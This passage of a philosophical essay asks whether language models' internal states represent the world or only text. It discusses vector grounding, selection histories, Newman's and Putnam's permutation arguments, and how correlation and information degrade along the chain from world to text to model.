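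For many subjects, though, the real structure and the word statistics may be too similar for a researcher to change a model's match to one without changing its match to the other. The changes should also be similar in size, since a large disturbance could harm a model whichever it was relying on. And a model might use the real structure at one layer and the word statistics at another, so a negative result at one layer wouldn't rule out use at another.

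Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this test in 2023. When they pushed two models' internal states away from those that fitted a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them toward those states helped only a little. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues never compared this with changing how well the states matched word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

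The right way to score a model's answers depends on how the model was trained. So if two models had the same internal states but different training, one could in principle count as exploiting a match between those states and word patterns, and the other as exploiting a match between those states and the world.

### A link to the world and a history of selection

Use can also be a condition on representing by carrying information, rather than by matching structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take up an old puzzle about how a computer's symbols could mean anything by themselves, rather than only to the people who interpret them. They ask the same question about vectors, and argue that a model's internal state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

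- **A causal-informational link.** The state carries information about the thing.
- **A history of selection.** The state has the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.

In a 2026 post about the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that the link can be long and indirect. People learn about quarks and ancient cities from instruments, books and other people, and a model learns about the world from text written by people who have interacted with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on such intermediaries.

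Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a good objection if the model's state is supposed to indicate that a coconut is present, but it is weaker for lasting facts. If Oslo had been much further south, people would have written different things about its winters, whether or not they were in Oslo when they wrote.

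But information alone doesn't determine what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026) explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when an animal sees a dog, but sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents dogs or badly lit horses, and the animal has made no mistake about the horse. There are also several causes between the dog and the brain state, including the reflected light and the image on the retina, and information alone doesn't determine which of them the state represents.

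A language model has the same problem, because a state that varies with Oslo's position also varies with what people believe and write about that position. The history of selection is meant to determine which of these the state represents. If training kept the state because it carried information about the city, then the state represents the city and can misrepresent it.

Landau and Keren use the same problem against strong readings of the platonic representation hypothesis. Even if two models arrange their states alike, we can't tell from this what any of those states has the function of tracking.

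### What training selects for

A 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it achieves by doing so. Next-token prediction concerns only language, but an ultimate function, such as giving accurate answers, can depend on the world.

Human feedback is the most straightforward case. In the paper's simplified example, a developer has a model that already follows instructions and asks judges to rank pairs of its answers only by truthfulness. A training algorithm then makes the more truthful answers more probable. Internal states that help the model answer accurately survive this training because they carry information about the facts. This doesn't require the model to be reliable. A state can have the function of tracking a city's position even when it gets the position wrong,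 just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* rejects this conclusion. It argues that ordinary next-word training gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts those states towards representing human beliefs rather than the world. The Warsaw example supports this, since judges can reward only what they take to be true. Shea's frog can't live on pellets that look like flies, but judges may reward a false answer that seems true. If they check answers carefully, their ratings will depend on the facts, but only through their beliefs.

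Some later training depends less on anyone's opinion, because developers use tasks whose outcomes a program can check. For example, a model may write code and receive a reward if the code passes a set of tests. Success then depends on what happens when a computer runs the code, which Bender and Koller's imagined model of Java had no record of. If the tests are poor, though, the training rewards passing them rather than solving the problem. The method also helps less with a question about a capital city, because the program compares the model's answer with a key that somebody wrote, and training with an out-of-date key would reward an out-of-date answer.

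In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss robots whose training connects images, language and movement. If a developer merely attaches a language model to a robot to translate commands into movements, the model's states don't come to represent anything new. But when training reinforces states because they helped the robot produce the right result, success depends on what happened in the room. This is a strong reason to think the robot's states represent the objects it handles, but it isn't obviously a reason to think they represent Oslo.

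Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-word training alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states encoded the board. When researchers changed the encoding of one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

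This is good evidence that training to predict can lead a model to use a hidden structure rather than surface patterns, but Othello is an unusually easy case. The rules are fixed and the list of moves determines the position on the board, so the model could work it out without any link to a physical board. Sentences about Norway don't determine Oslo's location in the same way. The paper accepts that most text is much messier than game records and limits its claim to certain domains.

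Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that a model's states may represent features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept, if training determines what those states represent. A direction that a researcher identifies as latitude using a probe might have the function of tracking something we have no word for. Othello-GPT's encoding illustrates this possibility, since it marks a disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, where a person would probably call it black or white.

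### Identical copies

Søgaard argues that tying representation to history has an absurd consequence. He imagines a language model that already converses so well that fine-tuning on human feedback changes none of its parameters. If only feedback gives words a reference to the world, then only the fine-tuned chatbot's words refer, even though it is identical to the original. People then upload both models to a website, and others download and copy them, until there are thousands of identical models, only some of which have words that refer.

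The objection targets Butlin and the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which put most weight on human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière can now reply that prediction alone may sometimes have given both models states about the world. That reply avoids the difference between the models only in domains where the argument about prediction works. In other domains, people who tie representation to history have at least three ways to respond.

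Defenders of this view could say that if fine-tuning changed nothing, it selected nothing, so neither model gained anything from it. But then a second model that needed one tiny adjustment might gain what the first did not, and Søgaard raises a similar objection to causal accounts of reference. A more promising answer is that selection can preserve a state as well as produce it. Natural selection often preserves a useful trait by removing variants that do worse. Similarly, if the feedback would have changed the chatbot's states had they led to false answers, it helped preserve them. The original model never passed such a test.

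The remaining response is to accept that identical systems can differ in what they represent. Philosophers have long discussed this possibility using Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a living person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once Swampman learns from feedback and its successful behaviour becomes stable. A copied model has a stronger claim to content than Swampman, because its parameters result from the original's training. It is reasonable to say that the copy inherits the original's functions, much as a reprinted map of Oslo is still a map of Oslo.

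Anyone persuaded by Twin Earth accepts that two models with identical vectors could refer to different liquids. Søgaard's example is harder to accept because the two models exist in the same world, learned from the same text, and differ only in a round of training that left no trace. They behave identically, so what they represent can't explain any difference in behavior. People who tie representation to history can reply that representation explains whether an output succeeds, not which output a model gives, since two models may both answer "Warsaw" and only one of them may be right.

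Søgaard also imagines two companies that each fine-tune a copy of the same model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist. By chance, they end up with identical models. Søgaard asks whether the same output from the two models would mean different things. On a history-based account, the meanings could differ only if the two kinds of training gave the same internal state different functions. The companies' intentions wouldn't be enough, because on this account meaning depends on which effects the training reinforced.

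### Which explanation counts

Shea's account also has to identify which match explains a system's success directly, rather than through another match. Søgaard reports an objection from the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks this choice seems to depend on which explanation is simpler or more useful. If so, what a state represents depends partly on the interests of whoever is explaining the system, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain representation as part of nature.

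A chatbot that gives good advice about trains illustrates the worry. A traveller might explain its success by its match with the geography of Europe, and an engineer by its match with the way people write about journeys. Williams's test would leave less room for choice, since it is a matter of fact which adjustment improves a given score more, although someone must first decide what to score.

Shea would look to the training history for this decision, but the history contains several causes of the same success. A judge rewarded an answer about Oslo's location because the judge believed it. The judge believed it because it was in an atlas, and it was in the atlas because of where Oslo is. Each of these causes helps explain why training reinforced the answer. Anyone who calls the city's position the real explanation is choosing one cause from among them.

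Egan prefers to rely on proper functions, meaning what something was selected or designed to do. Søgaard points out that this is ambiguous for language models too. The training algorithm selects states for predicting the next token, while developers select whole models for their ability to do things people want.

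## Newman's objection: whether structure alone picks anything out

The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, proved that it is easy to find structural matches that no system uses. He was criticising Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know only the structure of things we don't perceive. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, reports that Newman attended the lectures on which Russell based some of the book and helped Russell prepare two chapters.

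Newman defines sameness of structure as an isomorphism and gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line is nothing like knowing someone. The definition requires a relation among the members of each set, so dots with no lines have no structure to compare.

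### The proof

Suppose someone knows that a collection of things has a certain structure under some relation, but doesn't know which relation. Newman's claim is that this person knows nothing about the things except how many there are. To prove it, take a model's vectors, with a relation R among them, and any other set with the same number of members. Pair the vectors with those members one-to-one, in any way at all, and write f(a) for the partner of vector a. Now define a relation S on the second set:

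S(f(a), f(b)) if and only if R(a, b).

By this definition, S holds between two members exactly when R holds between their partners, so the pairing is an isomorphism and the second set has the model's structure. The proof depends only on the number of members. It also works for relations among three or more items and for several relations at once.

For example, take a model's vectors for Oslo, Berlin and Rome, and let R be "scores higher on a probe for latitude than". Oslo's vector scores highest and Rome's lowest. Take also a large apple, a banana and a lime. There are six ways to pair the vectors with the fruits:

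| Oslo's partner | Berlin's partner | Rome's partner | What R becomes among the fruits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| apple | banana | lime | is heavier than |
| lime | banana | apple | is lighter than |
| banana | apple | lime | is longer than |
| lime | apple | banana | is sourer than |
| apple | lime | banana | is rounder than |
| banana | lime | apple | is less round than |

All six succeed. With so few items, it is easy to find a familiar relation for every row, but the proof doesn't depend on finding one. With a thousand vectors and a thousand limes, a complete list of the pairs for which S holds would be enough.

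Newman thought this result made Russell's account of physics absurd. In his view, the claim that matter consists of atoms is a claim about structure. The London Underground has an "atomic" structure in the same sense, because one can describe it by giving the layout of each station and then a map that shows every station as a single dot. Physicists need evidence to find out whether matter has such a structure. But if they could say only that some relation or other gives matter this structure, the claim would be true of anything with enough parts, and they would not have needed experiments to establish it.

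Russell accepted the argument. In a letter of April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness reprints, he told Newman that his own claim about structure was "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed of having missed the point. He said he had always assumed that events we perceive can overlap in space and time with events we don't, and that we can perceive this kind of overlap among our own percepts. We would then know one relation directly and could ask what structure it gives to the rest of the world. Newman ends his article with much the same solution, but warns that it gives up the idea that our knowledge of the unperceived world is purely structural.

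### Ramsey sentences

The philosophers Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, extended the argument to theories that keep their observational terms. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces only the theoretical terms with variables. Suppose the theory of the charged rods is consistent and all its predictions about rubbing, attraction and repulsion are true. Demopoulos and Friedman argue that its Ramsey sentence must then be true as well, provided the world contains the right number of things, because one can always construct a property to play the part of charge, as in Newman's proof. The Ramsey sentence therefore adds almost nothing to the predictions.

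*Ramseyfication and structural realism* replies that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. A Ramsey sentence can indeed be false, because it can imply false predictions. But Russell wanted to know something about the causes of our observations, and this reply shows only that a Ramsey sentence constrains the observations themselves.

The reply is even less useful for a text-trained model, whose only observations are tokens. Suppose its hypothesis about what produced the tokens had a variable in place of every word except the names of tokens. The hypothesis would then be true whenever its predictions about tokens were true and the world contained enough things. That is hardly different from the view that the model represents only text. Chalmers thinks a mind without senses could have a real concept of causing. If the model had one, its hypothesis would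 have more content, because "these things cause people to write these tokens" isn't true of just any set of things.

Rudolf Carnap went further than Russell in the late 1920s. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, he hoped to define every scientific concept in terms of a single relation, remembered similarity between experiences, and then replace even that relation with a variable. Carnap himself recognised that if one shuffles the experiences and moves the relation along with them, the shuffled relation has the same structure as the original, so the structure can't single out remembered similarity. Carnap's proposal is the closest parallel to learning from text alone, where every word begins as a variable.

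### Putnam's permutations

Half a century after Newman, Hilary Putnam used a similar argument about what words refer to. Choose any way of rearranging the things in the world, for example by swapping Oslo with Rome and leaving everything else alone. Write h(x) for the thing that takes x's place, so that h(Oslo) is Rome, h(Rome) is Oslo and h(Berlin) is Berlin. Now reinterpret the language as follows:

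- Each name refers to h(x), where x is what it referred to before.
- Each predicate applies to h(x) if it applied to x before, and each relational phrase holds between h(x) and h(y) if it held between x and y before.

Suppose we reinterpret "Oslo" to refer to Rome and "Rome" to refer to Oslo. We also swap the two cities in the relation "is north of", so that Rome now bears it to Oslo. "Oslo is north of Rome" is then still true. If we reinterpret every other predicate in the same way, every other sentence also keeps its truth value, so a complete list of true sentences wouldn't determine whether "Oslo" refers to Oslo or to Rome.

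In 1981 Putnam gave an example to show that even the circumstances in which sentences would be true don't settle what their words refer to. Suppose "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" applies to trees whenever a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. When a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the two words apply to cats and mats as usual. In all other circumstances they apply to things that make "A cat is on a mat" false. The sentence is then true in exactly the circumstances in which a cat is on a mat. But since there are in fact cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries.

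Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating Putnam, and explains that the argument refutes the theory that a whole vocabulary can be introduced at once, as referring to whatever makes the total theory true. This fails because almost any world can make almost any theory true under some interpretation. Introducing a few names by description still works, because the other words in the descriptions already refer to something. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, or introduce "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" together for a couple who did different things and are related in a certain way.

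### "North of" as one more item

A text-trained model learns its whole vocabulary at once. It may seem to avoid Newman's objection because the text names the relations as well as the things. The model receives sentences such as "Oslo is north of Rome" rather than an unlabelled ordering of cities.

However, "north of" is also a phrase in the text, and the model learns it as it learns "Oslo", from the words around it. The phrase is part of the pattern, so anyone reinterpreting the pattern can reinterpret the phrase too. If "Oslo" means the lime, "Rome" means the banana and "north of" means "sourer than", then "Oslo is north of Rome" is true of the fruit.

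This particular interpretation soon fails as more text is added. The text will also include the facts that northern cities have long summer days and that one can fly from Oslo to Rome in about three hours, and no familiar facts about limes and bananas fit these sentences. But Putnam's argument doesn't require familiar relations. We can reinterpret "summer", "fly" and "hours" along with everything else, and each new sentence will keep its truth value. So no amount of text, considered only as a pattern, singles out the intended interpretation.

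The text can still contain information about geography. A coded atlas contains plenty, and someone who already knew what distances and directions were could probably break the code. Newman's objection is about what makes the code a code for cities.

### A fixed measure of distance

Søgaard responds to Newman in a footnote, partly by pointing out that a model's measure of distance is fixed. The measure is usually cosine distance, which for two vectors u and v is

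1 − (u · v)/(|u| |v|).

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way are at distance 0, and two at right angles are at distance 1. Nobody can choose a different measure after the fact to improve a match, so Søgaard concludes that a match between a model's representations and what they refer to isn't trivial.

But the measure is fixed only inside the model. In the earlier example with invented distances, we can pair Oslo with the apple, Berlin with the banana and Rome with the lime, and define the distance between two fruits as the model's distance between their paired cities. The apple is then 0.20 from the banana, the banana is 0.30 from the lime and the apple is 0.50 from the lime. These distances match the model's exactly, without any change to the model's own measure. The other five ways of pairing the cities with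 the fruits would work equally well.

If both measures are fixed, a match is much harder to get. Only one of the six ways to pair the three vectors with the three cities puts the model's distances in the same order as the distances on the ground. Newman would agree that such a match is informative, since his objection applies only to claims that leave the second relation open. It therefore doesn't apply to experiments that match language models with vision models, because a vision model has its own measure of distance. Those experiments bear on what Søgaard calls weak reference, which is reference to items in another representation. Strong reference is reference to the world itself. It requires something to determine that the kilometres between cities are the relevant distances, rather than the invented distances between fruits, and in an experiment the researcher decides this.

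Søgaard adds that models' matches with the world are homomorphisms at best. This may help with the objection that isomorphism runs in both directions while representation runs in only one. But it makes Newman's problem worse, because homomorphism is a weaker requirement. A homomorphism can merge items, so the model's three vectors could match two fruits, with Berlin and Rome both paired with the lime, or even a single apple. Newman allowed that the structuralist could know how many things there are, but a homomorphism can lose that information too.

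Søgaard's remaining point is that a world model, by definition, consists of interpretable relations. He calls a model's relations interpretable if some of them correspond to recognisable ones, such as distance in space, distance in time or being a kind of something. He also requires a world model to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, which excludes devices such as water clocks. Coverage doesn't affect Newman's proof, which works for sets of any size. Interpretability would exclude the gerrymandered relations among fruits, but it raises the question of who does the interpreting. A researcher recognises a direction among the vectors as latitude because they already know what latitude is and can check an atlas. That makes the model useful to the researcher, just as the coded atlas is useful to someone who knows geography, but it doesn't explain how the direction could be about latitude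 if nobody ever examined it. Søgaard could answer that distance in space is a genuine relation whether or not anyone recognises it, while the relation carried over to the fruits is an artefact. He would then be relying on a distinction between natural and unnatural relations.

### Natural relations

Newman considered this distinction but didn't think it would save Russell's view. He imagined four events, labelled a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the other three and links no other pair. Newman called the relation "fictitious" if it can be defined only by listing those pairs. Requiring the structure of the world to come from a "real" relation doesn't solve the problem, because having labels from different alphabets is a real relation with the same pattern. Newman argued that one can always find a relation like this, so a defender of Russell would also have to exclude trivial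 relations and count only important ones. He saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they link, and he didn't think importance could be a basic quality of the world.

Demopoulos and Friedman note that Carnap proposed something close to this. He called relations "founded" if they correspond to something natural that we can experience, rather than to an arbitrary list of pairs. This would exclude his shuffled relations. Since he couldn't define "founded", he suggested adopting it as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman here, and it is hard to see how logic could determine which relations people can experience.

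Lewis defends a version that doesn't depend on experience. Most possible classes and relations are gerrymandered, but a few follow what he calls "objective sameness and difference in nature", and these are the most eligible to be what words refer to. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. Words can still refer to things with little eligibility, as Lewis shows by referring to a thing made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The correct interpretation of a language best balances making people's theories true against giving their words eligible referents. "North of" would then refer to a direction on the Earth rather than some relation carried over to fruit, because the direction is far more natural.

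This is the best reply available to someone who wants structure to do most of the work. It applies to models as readily as to people, since eligibility depends on the world and not on who is speaking. But it has several costs:

- It requires nature itself to rank relations, apart from anyone's interests in them.
- It also requires this ranking to affect what words and vectors are about, and it isn't obvious why it should. Lewis's main argument is that Putnam's conclusion is incredible, so some constraint must prevent it. That is a reason to look for a constraint, but it doesn't show that naturalness is the right one.
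- Much of what people write about isn't very natural. "Capital city", "postage stamp" and "turquoise" all depend on human institutions or human eyes, so eligibility gives less help with them than with "gold" or "electron".
- Natural relations can compete with one another. Swap Oslo with Rome and read "north of" as "south of", and every sentence that ranks the two cities and Berlin by latitude stays true. South is as natural as north, so only other sentences, about snow or oranges for example, could exclude this reading.

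Newman also worried that, even if there were a special class of important relations, someone would need to show that these relations don't together generate every possible structure. The six fruit pairings illustrate the problem on a small scale. Being heavier, longer or sourer is an ordinary relation, so with only three items, limiting the choice to ordinary relations excludes none of the pairings. We can reasonably expect a body of text with millions of interlocking sentences to have far fewer natural interpretations, perhaps only one, but nobody has shown this.

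Shea excludes odd relations by requiring that a match explain a system's success. This assumes less because it doesn't need a ranking of relations built into nature, but Egan's objection about choosing among explanations still applies.

### Irregular structures

Another reply is that the structures in question are too irregular to match in more than one way. A symmetry of a structure is a way of rearranging its elements that leaves all the relations between them unchanged. The four corners of a square have eight symmetries, because the distances between them stay the same if the square is turned through 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or flipped about either diagonal or either line through the middle of opposite sides. So if a square on a map stands for a square field, eight of the 24 ways to pair their corners fit equally well. If the field is instead an irregular quadrilateral whose corners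 are six different distances apart, only one pairing with its map fits.

A perfectly even wheel of twelve hues could be mapped onto itself in 24 ways, so its structure couldn't distinguish red from green. Real colours are less regular, since the most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. A model's vectors for thousands of words are presumably more irregular still, which helps explain how unsupervised matching can succeed.

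However, this reply assumes that the distances on both sides are already given. Suppose instead that we have four fruits and no particular relation among them:

| | Square | Irregular quadrilateral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairings that fit a copy whose distances are given | 8 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Pairings that fit four fruits when no distances are given | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Different sets of distances this produces among the fruits | 3 | 24 |

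Every pairing works with the fruits, whatever the shape. The square produces only three different sets of distances, because only the fruit diagonally opposite the apple can vary. The irregular shape produces 24. In general, a structure with n items and s symmetries produces n!/s different relations on n things, where n! is the number of possible pairings. So the fewer symmetries a structure has, the more rival relations Newman's method produces.

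Irregularity solves a different problem. If someone tells us that a set of vectors encodes the distances between certain cities, an irregular arrangement can let us work out which vector goes with which city, but we can't learn from the irregularity that the vectors encode distances between cities.

### Relations that people already meant

The philosopher of science Alistair Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, thinks Newman's objection rests on a misunderstanding of the claim that two structures match. That claim makes sense only if both sides already had a structure. There are as many fractions as whole numbers, so one can pair them off and use the pairing to define a new order on the fractions that copies the order of the whole numbers. But this wouldn't persuade anyone that the two have the same order, because the question was about the order the fractions already had. In that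 order, there is always another fraction between any two, which isn't true of whole numbers.

Isaac also argues that a match supports a claim about representation only if there is some reason for it, such as a mechanism that produces it. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the part of a cat's brain that processes vision. They assumed that the cells mapped something in the scene, but the cells didn't respond to spots of light and dark. Then one fired when they pushed a slide too far into the projector and a line moved across the cat's view. They learned that such cells respond to edges moving at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a relation among the features of the scene that could affect those cells through the eye, rather than invent one that fitted the firing.

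Isaac doesn't think these relations need a special status in nature. For him, scientists' methods and earlier choices determine which relations are candidates. That explains well how researchers can make informative claims about structure, but it leaves open what would make a model's states represent something when no researcher is making such a claim. The mechanism that produced the states seems a more promising answer to that question than researchers' choices. For a text-trained model, that mechanism includes human writers. People who could already tell north from south wrote that Oslo is north of Rome, and training adjusted the model's vectors to fit sentences like theirs. Limes played no part in this, so they aren't candidates for what "Oslo" refers to, however well they fit the pattern.

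This is a good answer to Newman, but it abandons the claim that structure alone is enough to determine what a word refers to. The answer relies on the word's causal history to exclude the limes. Structure can still determine how accurately the model's states reflect the relations among cities, once something else has made those states about cities.

Putnam responded to answers of this kind by arguing that a causal account of reference is just more theory, and its sentences are as open to reinterpretation as any others. Suppose we say that "Oslo" refers to the city that caused people to use the word in a certain way. We can read "caused" as standing for some gerrymandered relation between limes and the word "Oslo", and the sentence still comes out true.

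Lewis answers that this confuses two requirements. Under a causal constraint, an interpretation must respect causation itself, which is different from making our *statements* about causation true. Giving the word "cause" a new meaning doesn't change what the constraint requires. Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep up the challenge for ever, since any answer must use words whose reference the sceptic can also question. He thinks this shows only that a person can be right and still be unable to win the debate.

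The distinction is unusually clear for language models. Many of them have trained on text about causal theories of reference, quite possibly including Kripke's and Putnam's own writing. That text is just more theory, because it adds sentences to the pattern without helping to connect the pattern to anything. But "Oslo" passed from the city to its inhabitants, and from them to the training text, through events that would have happened even if no philosopher had described them and the model had never read about reference. Still, Lewis's reply shows only that the rejoinder fails, not that a causal chain is enough for reference. Lewis himself preferred to combine descriptions that mention causes with the constraint of eligibility.

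The appeal to writers also assumes that the writers' own words refer to things through more than structure. Otherwise Newman's objection would apply to them as well, and the model would inherit a pattern that was never about anything in particular. Russell thought that people have direct knowledge of some relations among their percepts. Newman was more selective. He wrote to Russell in May 1928, in a letter Grattan-Guinness also reprints, that he seemed to grasp directly what it means for unperceived things to happen one after another, but not what it means for them to be apart in space. If he was right, "before" is easier to connect to the unperceived world than "north of". A text-trained model also encounters succession in the order of its tokens, but that order often differs from the order of the events, as in "Rome fell centuries after Carthage", which mentions the later event first.

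## Whether approximate matches survive being chained together

If something other than structure makes a model's states represent cities, how accurate they are depends on how much of the cities' arrangement reaches them through human writers. The argument for inherited structure assumes that matching is transitive, so that if the text matches the world and the model matches the text, the model matches the world.

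For exact matches this is easy to prove. Let f pair each city with its name in the text, and let g pair each name with a vector. Suppose that one city is north of another if and only if their names stand in some relation N in the text, and that two names stand in N if and only if their vectors stand in some relation V. Then for any cities x and y:

x is north of y if and only if V(g(f(x)), g(f(y))).

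Chaining two isomorphisms gives another isomorphism. Homomorphisms also compose, but each one can merge distinct items, and these mergers accumulate. If writers use "turquoise" for two shades that a painter would distinguish, the text has one item for both, and no later pairing can separate them. If the model then gives "turquoise" and "teal" the same vector, it has one vector for at least three shades.

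The proof also requires both matches to involve the same relation N. Suppose people's descriptions of winters order a set of cities exactly by latitude, while the number of mentions each city gets orders them exactly by population. A model whose vectors captured only the number of mentions would match the text perfectly in one respect, and the text would match the latitudes perfectly in another, but the model needn't contain anything about latitude.

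### Correlations along a chain

Real models match text only approximately, and text matches the world only approximately. Three tables could list distances between the same pairs of cities: on the ground, in the text (measured, for example, by how rarely people mention the two cities together), and between the model's vectors. If the ground and text distances correlate at r, and the text and model distances at s, how low could the correlation between the ground and model distances be?

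The essay *when is correlation transitive* derives the answer by treating each column of numbers as a vector. Subtract the column's average from every entry, then rescale the column so that its length is 1. The correlation between two columns is now their dot product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. Call the columns w for the world, t for the text and m for the model, and split w and m into a part that points along t and a part at right angles to it:

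w = r t + √(1 − r²) u

m = s t + √(1 − s²) v

Here u and v have length 1. The vector u stands for what the ground distances contain that the text doesn't reflect, and v for the model's own departures from the text. When we multiply the two lines, the products of t with u and v are zero, which leaves

w · m = rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) (u · v).

Since u · v lies between −1 and 1, the world and the model correlate at no less than

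rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

The correlation really can fall that low, because nothing in the two known correlations prevents u and v from pointing in opposite directions. When both links are equally good, the results are:

| Correlation at each link | Lowest possible result | Result if u and v are unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

If both links in a chain have the same correlation, the two ends are certain to correlate positively only when that correlation is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. Suppose that how often a text mentions two cities together depends equally on how close the cities are and how important they are, and that closeness and importance are unrelated. Joint mentions then correlate with each at 0.71. A model that picked up only importance would also correlate with the text at 0.71, but it wouldn't correlate with closeness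 at all.

The four cities show how something similar could happen through exaggeration. Let the invented distances that earlier belonged to a model describe the text instead, and add a new model trained on that text:

| Pair | Rank on the ground | Rank in text (invented) | Rank in model (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rome–Tunis | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Oslo–Berlin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Berlin–Rome | 3 | 2 | 2 |
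| Berlin–Tunis | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Oslo–Rome | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Oslo–Tunis | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.77 between the ground and the text and 0.71 between the text and the model, but only 0.14 between the ground and the model. The writers placed Tunis somewhat too far from Rome and Berlin, and the model exaggerated the error, placing Tunis further from every European city than those cities are from one another.

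The worst case is unusual. The essay proves that if the three vectors are otherwise random, the average result is rs. That is a reasonable first guess for a text-trained model, because the model learns about the world through the text, so there is no reason to expect a random departure from the text to point either towards the world or away from it. But not all departures are random. Exaggeration makes the result worse than rs. The model could also depart from the joint mentions in the direction of the truth, because it trains on all of the text, and a table of joint mentions summarises only one aspect of it. For example, a few almanacs might give the true distance from Rome to Tunis.

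GloVe's similarities for object words correlated at 0.678 with similarities from people's judgements of images. Suppose, generously, that those judgements correlate at 0.9 with some independent measurement of the objects. We could then expect GloVe to correlate with the measurement at about 0.61, but we could be sure only that the correlation was at least 0.29. Each additional link lowers this minimum. If every link is 0.9, the minimum is 0.22 after three links, and after four even a positive correlation is not guaranteed. One can easily count four links between a city and a model: what people saw, what they remembered, what they wrote and what training extracted.

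For places, we can avoid the problem by comparing the model's vectors directly with a map. The bound matters most where no independent table exists, for example, on how alike two extinct languages sounded. It also matters to the argument for inherited structure, which infers that the model matches the world because the model matches human descriptions and those descriptions match the world.

### Errors that only add up

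Other measures of mismatch, such as the angle between vectors, behave better. Cook (2019) points out in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* that these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between X and Z is never more than the sum of the angles from X to Y and from Y to Z. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. Two such angles add up to at most 52 degrees, whose cosine is 0.62, the same figure as before. The sharp losses in the table above come partly from the correlation scale. An angle of 26 degrees is already more than a quarter of the way to a right angle, where the correlation is zero, even though a correlation of 0.9 sounds close to perfect.

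We can also measure distortion as the largest error in any single distance. Suppose that, after converting everything to kilometres, each distance in the text is wrong by at most 100 and each distance in the model differs from the text's by at most 150. The model's distance between any two cities is then within 250 kilometres of the truth, since in the worst case the two errors have the same sign and add up. If the errors at successive links are at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … . The argument for inherited structure needs this kind of transitivity. The total error can still be large over a long chain of good links, but each link adds at most its own ε.

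This standard is demanding, though, because one badly described pair determines the figure for the whole text. Small errors can also change the order of distances. Rome is 600 kilometres from Tunis and Oslo is 840 from Berlin, so a model that may be wrong by up to 250 kilometres in either direction on each distance could reverse their order. We can rely on it to order two distances correctly only if they differ by more than 500 kilometres.

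Lists of nearest neighbours, which researchers use to compare language models with vision models, fall in between. If seven of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the ground are also among its ten nearest in the text, and seven of those ten in the text are also among its ten nearest in the model, then at least four cities must be on all three lists. If the overlap is only five at each link, the ground and model lists may share no cities. Huh et al. and Koepke et al. found small overlaps between vision and language models, so adding another link with an equally small overlap could leave no neighbours in common.

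### What computation can and can't add

Correlations and distances each capture one aspect of a match. Information theory gives a limit that covers every aspect at once. The mutual information between two things, written I(W; T), is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let W be the facts about the world, T the whole training text and M the trained model. If the model has no source apart from the text, then

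I(W; M) = I(W; T) − I(W; T | M).

The last term is what the text could still tell someone about the world if they already had the model. It can't be negative, so

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T).

By the data-processing inequality, a model that learns about the world only through text can't carry more information about the world than the text does. If a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers and the text gives the right one nine times out of ten, the text carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. If the model then reproduces the text's answer nine times out of ten, whether or not that answer is right, the model is right 82 per cent of the time. This includes 81 per cent of cases in which neither makes a mistake and 1 per cent in which their mistakes cancel out. The model's answer therefore carries only 0.32 bits.

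The inequality limits a model to the information in its sources, including any human feedback, but that information can go beyond what any reader has noticed in the text. For example, a railway timetable contains no map, but multidimensional scaling of the journey times between stations would produce a rough one. The scaling adds no information about where the stations are and only puts what the timetable already contained into a usable form.

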